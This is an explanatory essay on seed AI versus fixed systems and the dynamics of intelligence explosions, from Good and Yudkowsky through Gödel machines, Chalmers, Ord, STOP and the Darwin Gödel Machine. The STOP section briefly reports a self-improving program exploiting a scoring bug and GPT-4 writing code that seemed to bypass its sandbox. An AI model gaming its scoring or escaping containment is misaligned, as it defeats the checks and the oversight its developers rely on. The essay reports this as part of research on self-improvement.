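# Seed AI, Fixed Systems and the First Intelligence Explosion

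## What a seed AI is and how it differs from a fixed system

An intelligence explosion is a sustained process in which AI systems produce more capable AI systems at a rising pace, ending far above human ability. The usual candidate for starting one is a seed AI, an AI that people build to understand and rewrite its own design. A fixed system, like most software, does not rewrite its own program, though its memory, data and outputs may change. A chess engine, for example, runs the same program on its last day as on its first. Whether only a seed AI could start an intelligence explosion depends partly on what counts as "the system", which is harder to settle than it first appears.

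Futurists are no longer the main people discussing this subject. Chan, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe human-level AI as a concrete goal for many of the largest AI organisations over the next decade, and ask how AI might continue to develop after that.

### Good's argument and two relatives

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and those machines could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine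 would therefore be the last invention that people need to make.

The first turn of this loop is fairly convincing. If humans managed to design the machine, and the machine is a much better designer than humans are, it can probably improve on their work. For the later turns, each gain in intelligence must also add enough design ability to produce the next one, and the problems may get harder. Good doesn't address this requirement in his paragraph, but the philosopher David Chalmers later made it an explicit premise.

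People often quote the passage without its last clause, which *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* keeps. According to that clause, the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a prediction included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Nobody did, but this counts more against his timing than against his argument, since no step in the argument depends on a date.

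Good's machine designs other machines. Although he does not say so, a machine whose own code never changed would satisfy his argument if it were a good enough designer.

John von Neumann had reached a similar idea by thinking about how machines build other machines, in lectures at Illinois in December 1949 that were published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). He wanted to explain how living things could descend from far simpler ancestors when machines seem able to build only machines simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another must hold a complete description of it, plus rules for putting it together. Von Neumann proposed that machines with fewer than a certain number of parts can build only simpler machines, but that above this threshold, given the right arrangement, construction "can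 become explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and can do more. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but conceded that he had no good estimate and that nobody yet knew how to measure complication. His conjecture is about construction and gives little indication of how fast an explosion would go.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement, before it could improve itself substantially. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints his view. The programs of 1966 could only improve programs much simpler than themselves, which put them below something like von Neumann's threshold. Minsky expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once programs had a real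 capacity for self-improvement.

### Where the term "seed AI" comes from

The name that stuck for self-improving programs like Minsky's, "seed AI", came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied on 24 November 1999 to a mailing-list post that had likened seed AI to the evolution of life. He wrote that he had invented the term and that it meant something more specific. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the extra intelligence for the next redesign, and continues until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology and so build new infrastructure quickly.

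Rob Harris, the other man in the exchange, was not entirely satisfied. He had seen "seed AI" on a philosophy list about eight months earlier and had taken it for a flashy name for artificial life. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, replied that he had published the term before then, but that artificial-life researchers might have reinvented it with another meaning. The evidence that he coined it is largely his own word. LessWrong also credits him, but he founded that forum, so it is not really an independent source.

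Harris also asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything, and Yudkowsky referred him to a section of a design document. The question was fair, because many programs rewrite their own code without any understanding, and the definition needs a way to exclude them.

*General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) treats the subject at greater length and supplies the background theory for *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The default scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is a single seed AI, "designed for self-improvement", that becomes superintelligent and then develops advanced technology as fast as the physical materials allow. Yudkowsky considered this both the most likely outcome and the prudent one to plan for. The Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self Improvement* also distinguishes seed AI by its designers' intent. Any sufficiently intelligent AI could improve itself,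 but a seed AI is designed to gain intelligence mainly in this way.

In LessWrong's definition, a seed AI starts with minimal intelligence, but an estimate by Yudkowsky implies that most of the work comes before it begins improving itself. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the AI self-improving and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for an AI that benefits humans and does not harm them.

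### What can change inside an AI system

Saying that an AI "changes itself" is vague without specifying which of at least five parts changes. Stored data is whatever the system reads and writes as it works, such as a board position, a conversation or a file of notes. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine what output it gives for each input. The scaffold is the ordinary code that prompts a model, gives it tools and checks its work. The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. The hardware is the physical equipment that stores and runs all of these.

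These can change separately, and four familiar kinds of system differ in which of them do.

| System | Stored data | Weights | Scaffold or other code | Learning algorithm | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program during a game | Changes | None needed | Fixed | None needed | Fixed |
| Frozen language model in use | Changes | Fixed | Fixed, unless a person or the model edits it | Not running | Fixed |
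| Model in training | Changes | Change | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Program that edits its own source | Changes | May change, if it has any | Changes | May change, if the program contains it | Fixed |

A chess program is the plainest example of a fixed system. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, relied on brute force. It scored positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features. During a game, the position changes and search results accumulate, but the rules for searching and scoring stay as the engineers wrote them. A frozen language model is far more capable but is fixed in much the same way, because its weights no longer change, however much text it produces.

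When a model is trained, a separate algorithm adjusts its parameters, sometimes billions of them. This can look like self-improvement because the model gets better at its task, but the training algorithm does not improve. Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses Yudkowsky's term "non-recursive optimisation" for this process.

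Researchers can also let the learning algorithm itself change. KAUST, a Saudi university, describes a method by Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber that searches for new learning algorithms, some of which begin to rival backpropagation, the standard hand-designed procedure. But the procedure that does the searching then stays fixed. The part that makes the changes can itself change only in the table's last row.

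### Three levels of self-change

Even a program that edits its own source may get nowhere, and Yampolskiy's three levels help to show why. The lowest is self-modification, which brings no improvement. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to look different to detection software while doing exactly the same thing as before. (This is the sort of program that Harris's question about understanding ought to exclude.)

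The next category is self-improvement, where the system does get better, usually by tuning itself within a fixed design. A genetic algorithm, for example, breeds and tests variants of a set of parameters and keeps those that score best. Gains tend to shrink quickly once the easy ones have been made. Yampolskiy's best illustration is a program that optimises other programs for speed and then runs on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The percentages are illustrative, not measurements, but the example is useful because it shows that improvement can stop even when a program works directly on itself.

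The highest category in Yampolskiy's classification is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement also makes the system better at making the next one. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify, but buying more memory would not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself. The example is hypothetical, and Yampolskiy knew of no working software in this category when he wrote, though current self-improving programs may have changed that.

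Yampolskiy also describes a true recursive self-improver as one that theorists expect to escape diminishing returns, with improvements growing larger over time. That expectation is better left out of the definition, because a system could improve its own ability to improve for three rounds and then stall. It would have improved itself recursively without causing an intelligence explosion, and people disagree about whether real systems would stall.

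### Where the system ends

If a company uses a frozen language model to write the training code for its next model, whether the system is fixed or self-improving depends on what we count as part of it. The weights alone are a fixed system. The model and its scaffold together form a system that rewrites part of itself, if the model can edit the scaffold. The whole company, with its engineers, training code and data centres, is a self-improving system that uses a fixed model as one of its tools. Yampolskiy called mixed arrangements like this indirect recursive improvement, and reserved "direct" for a system that makes all the modifications itself. He was reluctant to call ordinary human-led AI research self-improvement, on the grounds that the scientists themselves were not getting smarter.

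A seed AI can also look fixed, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. This point is not made in the sources above, but a program that rewrites its source still runs on a processor, which treats the program as data and keeps the same instruction set throughout. A seed AI may need some permanent software too. Yampolskiy asks whether certain segments, such as the encoded goals or the module that verifies each change, would have to stay the same through every rewrite, much as some stretches of DNA are nearly identical across related species.

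Once most of a seed AI's original code has gone, it is unclear what "self" refers to. Yampolskiy suggests dropping the idea of a persisting self and saying that the system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. By that description, a seed AI does what Good's machine does, except that the seed AI's new version replaces the old one, whereas Good's machine builds a separate successor and can go on existing alongside it.

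The labels "seed AI" and "fixed system" are still useful if we first define what counts as the system. The simplest choice is to count only the code that the builders delivered. If that code never changes, the system is fixed, even if it accumulates memories or builds successors. If the builders designed the code to understand and rewrite itself, it is a seed AI.

### Simulating a system and predicting it

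A fixed system might also gain access to self-improvement indirectly, by watching a seed AI or by simulating one with either an emulation or a coarse model. An emulation carries out the same computation as the system it copies. An emulation of a seed AI would therefore go through every redesign that the original would and arrive at the same designs, probably using at least a comparable amount of computing. A coarse model predicts some features of a system without running it. For example, a curve relating each generation's ability to the next takes little computing and might indicate roughly when the tenth generation will arrive, but nobody could derive the tenth generation's source code from it.

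Some machines have no shortcut that fully predicts their behaviour. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* reproduces remarks by the logician Kurt Gödel on one example, the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. No procedure predicts its behaviour in every case, so a complete description would have to list the cases one at a time. A coarse model could still describe particular features reasonably well, just as we can know that a kettle will boil without tracking every molecule.

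A predictor is a system whose task is to output likely observations or answers, not to act. It can do this by emulation, with a coarse model, or with a mixture of the two. The method matters because a predictor that emulates a seed AI to predict its next action has a seed AI running inside it, even if the predictor's own program never changes.

This raises three questions. Could a seed AI start an intelligence explosion? Could a fixed system reach one by building successors, or by simulating or observing a self-improving system? Could anyone forecast either event before it happened for the first time?

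## How a seed AI would improve itself, and when the process would accelerate

A seed AI would improve itself in cycles. It would inspect its own design, propose a change, test the change or prove that it helps, install it, and start again from the new design. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each cycle improves the system and how long each cycle takes.

Suppose an AI spends 30% of its computing time on one search routine. It writes a version that runs twice as fast, compares the two on a thousand stored problems, and keeps the new one because the answers are just as good. That saves 15% of its computing time. If the AI also uses this routine to look for improvements, the next cycle will be a little quicker, so the change counts as recursive self-improvement. But the next cycle needs a new idea, because the AI has already used this one.

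### Why compilers don't take off

A common objection here is that optimising compilers can already run on themselves, and nothing dramatic happens. A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for a processor, and an optimising compiler also makes those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, engineers can run it on its own source code to get a faster compiler. Compiling the same source code again with the faster compiler brings no further gain.

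An optimising compiler must not change what a program computes, so a compiler that has optimised itself produces exactly the same translations as before, including the translation of itself. As the Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) puts it, the optimised version may compile faster but cannot compile better, because it will never find an optimisation that the earlier version missed. Yampolskiy's hypothetical program optimiser levels off in much the same way.

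Besides being able to work on its own code, a seed AI would have to understand what each part of its design is for, and replace parts with new ones that do something different and better. This kind of understanding may come in degrees, since tools that restructure code automatically already contain some knowledge of how programs work, and it's hard to say in advance how much would be enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expected nearly every self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help, "like all current AIs", or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow range of systems in between that improve slowly and steadily. Compilers do get stuck, as he predicted, but they aren't evidence that other systems would break through.

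### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the most exact description of the cycle, in a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One is an ordinary problem solver, possibly a poor one, that deals with the outside world. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of the machine's software. A rewrite can replace the problem solver or the proof searcher itself.

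To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs a set of axioms. These describe how each hardware instruction works, what each operation costs, what the initial code is, what the designers know about the environment, and how to reason with probabilities. (A program can contain a full description of itself without an infinite regress, just as some programs print their own source code.) The axioms also define the goal, a number called utility. In the standard version, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

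u = expected value of r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)

Here r is the reward at each time step and T is the last step. Searching for proofs takes time that could be used to earn reward, so that lost reward counts too.

The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove a particular theorem about each one:

u(run the rewrite at time t) > u(don't run it, and keep searching)

Once the system has a proof, a checking routine confirms that time t has not passed and transfers control to the rewrite, which may then overwrite almost everything.

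The right-hand side makes this test demanding because the value of waiting includes the chance that the machine might find a much better rewrite tomorrow if it keeps searching. The machine must therefore prove that this rewrite is worth making now, given everything it might find later. Because reward counts until the end of the machine's life, the proof must also cover the effect on all later rewrites. A change that brought quick rewards but badly damaged the search for improvements would fail, unless the rewards were worth the loss.

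Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", which is true in a narrow sense. If the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite is better than waiting, according to the machine's own utility function and given its original search method. The new program may still be far from the best possible.

Some of these proofs could be short. If a rewrite would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and installing it would take a negligible fraction of the machine's life, the machine only has to prove which option is better, without calculating the value of either.

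In general, though, the search takes an extremely large amount of computation, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Schmidhuber's searcher reduces the problem by trying programs that write proofs, because some of these programs are much shorter than the proofs they produce. Each program gets a share of the search time that shrinks with its length. In a language with ten instructions, for example, a program 20 instructions long would get about one part in 10²⁰. If that program needed one second to write the crucial proof, the machine would find the proof after roughly 10²⁰ seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

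Schmidhuber answers that a Gödel machine can shrink this factor by rewriting its searcher. He contrasts it with designs by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, whose proof searchers can never change. He puts the slowdowns in those designs at far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Being able to rewrite the searcher is a real advantage, but the machine has to find its first useful rewrite with the original, slow search.

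Some good rewrites will also have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these might include the statement that a certain rewrite would help. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. I think most of this reply fails for ordinary engineering, where people constantly adopt changes because they did well in tests.

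Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm let a program modify itself, kept the changes after which reward rose faster, and undid the others. Testing changes this way takes far less computation than proving them beneficial, but a change that passes a thousand tests can still fail on the next problem. A practical seed AI would probably have to accept that risk. Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that nobody had yet implemented a Gödel machine and that there were large practical obstacles to using one as a route to AI.

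Even a working Gödel machine might not keep improving. Suppose it earns the most reward by pressing a lever as fast as possible, forever. It might then prove that it should delete its proof searcher, which only takes time away from pressing the lever. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that each rewrite is worth making, but not that rewrites will be large or frequent, or that they will continue.

### Chalmers's induction

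Chalmers gives an argument for why the improvements might continue. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues by mathematical induction, in which each case leads to the next, that AI+ would lead to AI++ unless something intervened.

Suppose AI₀ creates AI₁, the first AI+. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀, so it should be able to design a better system than AI₀ could. AI₀'s best design was at least as good as AI₁, so AI₁ should be able to design a system better than itself, AI₂. By the same reasoning, AI₂ should be able to design a better AI₃, and so on. If every step is large enough, the sequence eventually reaches AI++.

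The crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Because many people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, Chalmers also gives a version that doesn't mention it. Take any capacity G that we can measure, such as programming ability. A system's G′ is the highest level of G in any system that it could create. The argument then needs two conditions:

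- G′ is greater than G for the starting system, which is the base case of the induction.
- If system a has more G than system b, then G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b).

Suppose a programmer has a G of 100 and can write a program with a G of 110. The program has 10% more G than the programmer, so by the second condition its G′ must be at least 10% higher than the programmer's. It can therefore write a program with a G of at least 121, which can write one with at least 133.1, and so on. After n generations, G is at least 1.1ⁿ times its starting value, so it passes 100 times that value by the 49th generation.

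In this example, the thesis has to hold for only 49 generations of one kind of system, not for every possible mind or forever. Whether it holds depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If we measured the same programs by the logarithm of G, each generation would add the same amount and the percentage gains would shrink. Chalmers accepts this and limits his argument to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

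A rise in G would also matter much less if no other ability rose with it. A system could become extraordinarily good at writing programs that write programs while remaining mediocre at medicine. Chalmers suspects that enough other abilities would rise too, but he calls this an open question. His conclusion also depends on the systems using their abilities. A disaster could stop them, people could prevent the next step, or an AI might not want to create a successor. He thinks such motives are the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

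### Can a machine design something better than itself?

A theorem in Alexander (2019), *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, seems to rule out even one step of the induction. Alexander imagines cutting an AI off from the world and giving it unlimited time to list the mathematical facts it knows. He then scores the AI with ordinals, which continue the count past all the whole numbers to ω, then ω + 1, and so on.

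Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and a program that prints that program stands for 1. A program that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever stands for ω. An AI's score is the smallest ordinal greater than all those whose programs it knows to stand for ordinals. Alexander chose this measure because reaching larger and larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and generalisation.

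His theorem is that if machine A knows machine B's code, and knows that B believes only true things, then A scores higher than B. In the proof, A uses B's code to write a program that prints every ordinal program on B's list. Since A knows that B believes only true things, A knows that every program on the list stands for an ordinal. A's new program must then stand for an ordinal too, one larger than any on B's list.

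Alexander argues that a designer would normally know its creation's code and make sure it didn't believe mathematical falsehoods. If so, the designer always ranks above its creation on his measure. He also shows that, whether or not one accepts the measure, there can be no infinite sequence of machines in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, because ordinals cannot decrease for ever.

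The theorem is correct, but it has less bearing on an intelligence explosion than it first appears to. An engineer can know every line of a chess engine and still lose to it, because knowing what a program would eventually conclude is different from reaching that conclusion in time. Alexander's measure gives every machine unlimited time, so it ignores speed. A designer that relies on tests also doesn't know that its successor has no false beliefs. The result about infinite sequences doesn't by itself rule out a sequence of 49.

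Alexander also points out a loophole. Two machines could each write half of a third machine's code and keep their halves secret, so that neither knew the whole. He reasonably concludes only that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion".

### Three ways for the gains to add up

If machines can design better machines, the result still depends on the size and timing of the gains. Chalmers's figures give three useful cases.

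Suppose first that every generation is 10% better than the last and takes two years to produce. Growth is exponential but slow, at about 4.9% a year, with a doubling every 14.5 years. Reaching 100 times the starting level takes 98 years. If each generation took a week instead, reaching that level would take 49 weeks.

Now suppose each generation is also twice as fast as the last, and so takes half as long to produce the next. Chalmers traces this idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. The generations take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which never add up to more than four years. Mathematically, unlimited generations fit into four years, and ability rises past every finite level. In practice, the process would break down well before then. The 49th generation would have to follow the 48th within a quarter of a microsecond, in which light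 travels less than 75 metres.

In the last case the gains shrink, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on. The product of 1.1, 1.05, 1.025 and the rest approaches 1.21, so the system ends up about 21% better than it started. Most of that improvement comes from the first three generations.

| | 10% gains, two years each | 10% gains, time halves | Gains halve, two years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level after 10 generations (start = 1) | 2.59 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
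| Time taken by 10 generations | 20 years | Just under 4 years | 20 years |
| Time to reach 100 times the start | 98 years | Just under 4 years | Never |

Greater speed would not rescue the third case. If its generation time halved as well, the system would run through unlimited generations in four years and still be only 21% better. (It would be far faster, though, and Chalmers notes that a small gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed could have some of the effects of an explosion.)

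Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he suspects that returns would increase instead. He argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing also had colleagues, training and good timing, so it doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from ability.

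### Are the improvements too hard to find?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes the case for diminishing returns with an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

growth in intelligence = effort put into improvement ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in step with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall considers the case where recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, for example because the system makes the easy discoveries first. At high levels of intelligence the two increases cancel out, so intelligence would keep growing linearly, by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than explode.

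He then looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. An ideal predictor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for different hypotheses, and updates it correctly as data come in. It can calculate the update more accurately until the calculation is exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose a better prior without evidence, because a prior is by definition the set of probabilities it has before any evidence. It can also collect better data, but only by interacting with the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't improve very much by rewriting its algorithms alone.

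The main weakness of this argument is that it establishes limits without showing that any system is close to them. Exact updating over a rich set of hypotheses takes far too much computing for any real machine, so real predictors use approximations, and better approximations could bring large gains. A system could also learn more from existing data or rent more hardware. Benthall himself says that his case is "not a decisive argument" against an explosion. But his point about data seems right, and it suggests that some cycles of self-improvement would have to wait for experiments.

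Other people argue from computational hardness that self-improvement would stall. Yudkowsky rejects this view but describes a version of it, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". For many problems in computer science, each further step in performance requires multiplying the computing power. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself would then gain only about log(w). If w is one million and the logarithm is base ten, the gain is 6. If the AI adds that 6 to its work and tries again, the gain rises to about 6.000003, so reinvesting it achieves almost nothing.

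Yudkowsky replies that evolution did not need ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains, and that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. He admits that this is hard to quantify. Human evolution is decent evidence that gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more resources, but the evidence comes from a single lineage, and engineers may face different difficulties.

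Pessimism about hardness recently lost one formal support, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this conjecture, solving the hardest cases of 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of whether any assignment of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions with three parts each. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Any limit on self-improvement that depends on this hypothesis therefore no longer has a basis.

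But hardness in general has not gone away. The New York Times (2026) reports in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* that it's still an open question whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A problem can take less than exponential time and still be very hard. As an invented example, suppose the number of steps for n variables falls from 2ⁿ to 2 to the power of n/log₂(n). An algorithm limited to 2¹⁰⁰ steps could then handle about 1,000 variables instead of 100, but doubling the number of steps would add only about 12 more variables.

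Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle whether an AI could keep improving, because such results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and a designer often needs only a good answer to a typical one. In the refutation, an AI also found an algorithm that many computer scientists had assumed could not exist, which should make us more cautious about claims that the best algorithms have already been found.

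### Why the generation time matters so much

The first two cases above have the same 10% gains and differ only in generation time. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, is a physical example of the same effect. According to Yudkowsky, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. Some of those neutrons emerged only after a delay, so the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for the team to shut it down safely. Without delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same figure of 1.0006.

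Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August, works out what this means for AI. He begins with the kind of equation that economists use, where A is some measure of an AI's capability:

dA/dt = kAʳ

The left-hand side is the speed at which A grows, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Growth is linear if r is 0 and exponential if r is 1. If r is greater than 1, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity, so A passes every finite level before some fixed date.

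Recent models reach this equation by treating AI systems as researchers. Research labour equals computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so greater efficiency provides more labour, which raises efficiency further. In these models r equals 1 + λ − β. λ is at most 1, and is lower when extra researchers duplicate each other's work. β is higher the faster ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.3, r is 1.2 and there is an asymptote. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Ord points out that these models describe an explosion in efficiency, and that we still lack a good model of rising intelligence.

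In this equation, anything faster than exponential growth leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation and that other growth laws fall in between:

| Speed of growth, dA/dt | How A grows over time | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | In a straight line | No |
| √A | With the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | Doubly exponentially | No |
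| A (log A)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
| A² | As a hyperbola | Yes |

A law produces an asymptote if the total time A takes to grow to infinity is finite. We calculate that total by adding up the time needed for each small increase in A. The A log A law could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose with log A, because they learned a little from one another.

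All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system or chip takes time to produce, so Ord models growth in steps. If each step adds a finite amount to A and the generation time never falls below some minimum, A can't become infinite in a finite period, because only finitely many steps fit into it. For example, if each step adds A² to A and takes a fixed time, growth is doubly exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

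His theorem is that growth in steps has an asymptote if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many generations.
- The gains add up to infinity.

The generation times have a finite total only if they approach zero quickly enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the times approach zero but their total grows without limit. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite. Ord compares a system that follows the first schedule and multiplies its capability by 2 to the power of A in each generation with a system that follows the second and gains only 1/n. Only the second system has an asymptote, even though the first system's gains are vastly larger.

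Chalmers's figures illustrate the two conditions. Constant gains of 10% every two years fail the condition on time. Constant gains meet both conditions if the time between them keeps halving. Gains that keep halving fail the condition on gains, whatever the timing.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and improving the main training process for a model takes months. Changing a scaffold may take seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside it stays the same.

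A minimum generation time rules out an asymptote, but it may make little practical difference if it is short. In the earlier case of 10% gains with halving times, if no generation can take less than a day, the first ten generations still take just under four years in total, and the other 39 take a day each. The system reaches 100 times its starting level about 38 days after the four-year mark. If the minimum is a year, the same growth takes 50 years.

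Ord therefore pictures an explosion in which capability first grows exponentially, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. It then levels off as the system approaches some limit, which might come from hardware, training data or the type of algorithm, and could be well below the highest intelligence possible.

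We can't predict how such a curve will end from its early part. If an AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, the curve would never reach a vertical asymptote, though its early part would look like the approach to one. The choice of measure can also mislead. An AI's average time between mistakes on a set of tasks would go to infinity when it stopped making mistakes on them, even if it still couldn't do many other things.

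Change can be rapid even if growth is no faster than exponential. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

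## How close existing systems come to a seed AI

Ord expects the gains from rewriting a scaffold to run out quickly if the model inside it stays the same. Since 2023 several groups have built systems that do this kind of rewriting, so we can partly check his guess. None is a full seed AI, because none rewrites the neural network that does most of its thinking, but the newer ones can change more of themselves. AI companies also have a larger, slower loop in which people and AI systems work together to produce new networks.

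### STOP, a scaffold that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early example around OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They started with a short program, the "improver", which takes a piece of code and a function that scores it, prompts GPT-4 for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Because the improver is also code, they could run it on its own source, run the improved version on its own source, and so on.

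To do this they needed a score for improvers. They used the average result on a set of practice tasks:

score of improver I = average of u(I(s)) over the practice tasks

Here s is a starting solution to a task, I(s) is what the improver turns it into, and u is the score on that task. So the loop selects improvers that are good at ordinary tasks, and relies on them also being good at improving improvers. An improver can be good at ordinary tasks but bad at improving improvers, so a round of self-improvement can make the program worse.

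The practice task used ten-bit strings, each labeled according to whether a secret subset of its bits contained an odd number of ones. Some labels were wrong, and the program had to predict the labels of new strings. The original improver scored about 61% with GPT-4, and the average over five runs rose during the first few rounds.

The gains carried over surprisingly well. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tested it, unchanged, on five tasks it had not practised. On 3-SAT problems the score rose from 21.2% with the original improver to 75.1%, and on a problem about dividing networks from 58.7% to 74.2%. On an assignment problem it barely moved, from 20.6% to 22.1%. GPT-4 had mostly written general search methods into the improver, such as keeping several good attempts and building on each, and these help with many problems.

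With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average score fell from round to round, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. This is a little like von Neumann's threshold, in that below some level of ability, a system's attempts to improve itself make it worse overall.

An early version of STOP also had a bug in its scoring function, which let a program reach an "accuracy" of over 1000% by returning its predictions in an unexpected format. A self-improving system will exploit such errors as readily as it makes real improvements, and STOP had no way to tell the two apart. In about 0.4% of 10,000 attempts, GPT-4 wrote code that seemed to bypass the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the code, usually with a comment about efficiency.

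Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changes. They also didn't think STOP's scaffolds were better than those of human experts.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a complete coding agent edit itself. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading, writing and running code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but this system tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help. It also keeps a whole population of agents, as evolution does. Each cycle works like this:

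1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only one. A high score raises an agent's chances, and having many children already lowers them.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it passes. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

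After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from quite ordinary changes. For example, agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The best agent did about as well as the best human-designed, open-source agent for SWE-bench that the benchmark's organisers had checked.

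To test whether this improvement was recursive, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the first agent made all the modifications, no matter how good its descendants became. That version improved early on but soon tapered off, whereas the full system kept improving. So the later agents were better at modifying agents than the first one was, which is recursive self-improvement by the definition used here. Removing the archive also hurt performance, because each bad change then became the starting point for the next one. In the full SWE-bench run, performance fell twice in the line of agents leading to the best agent.

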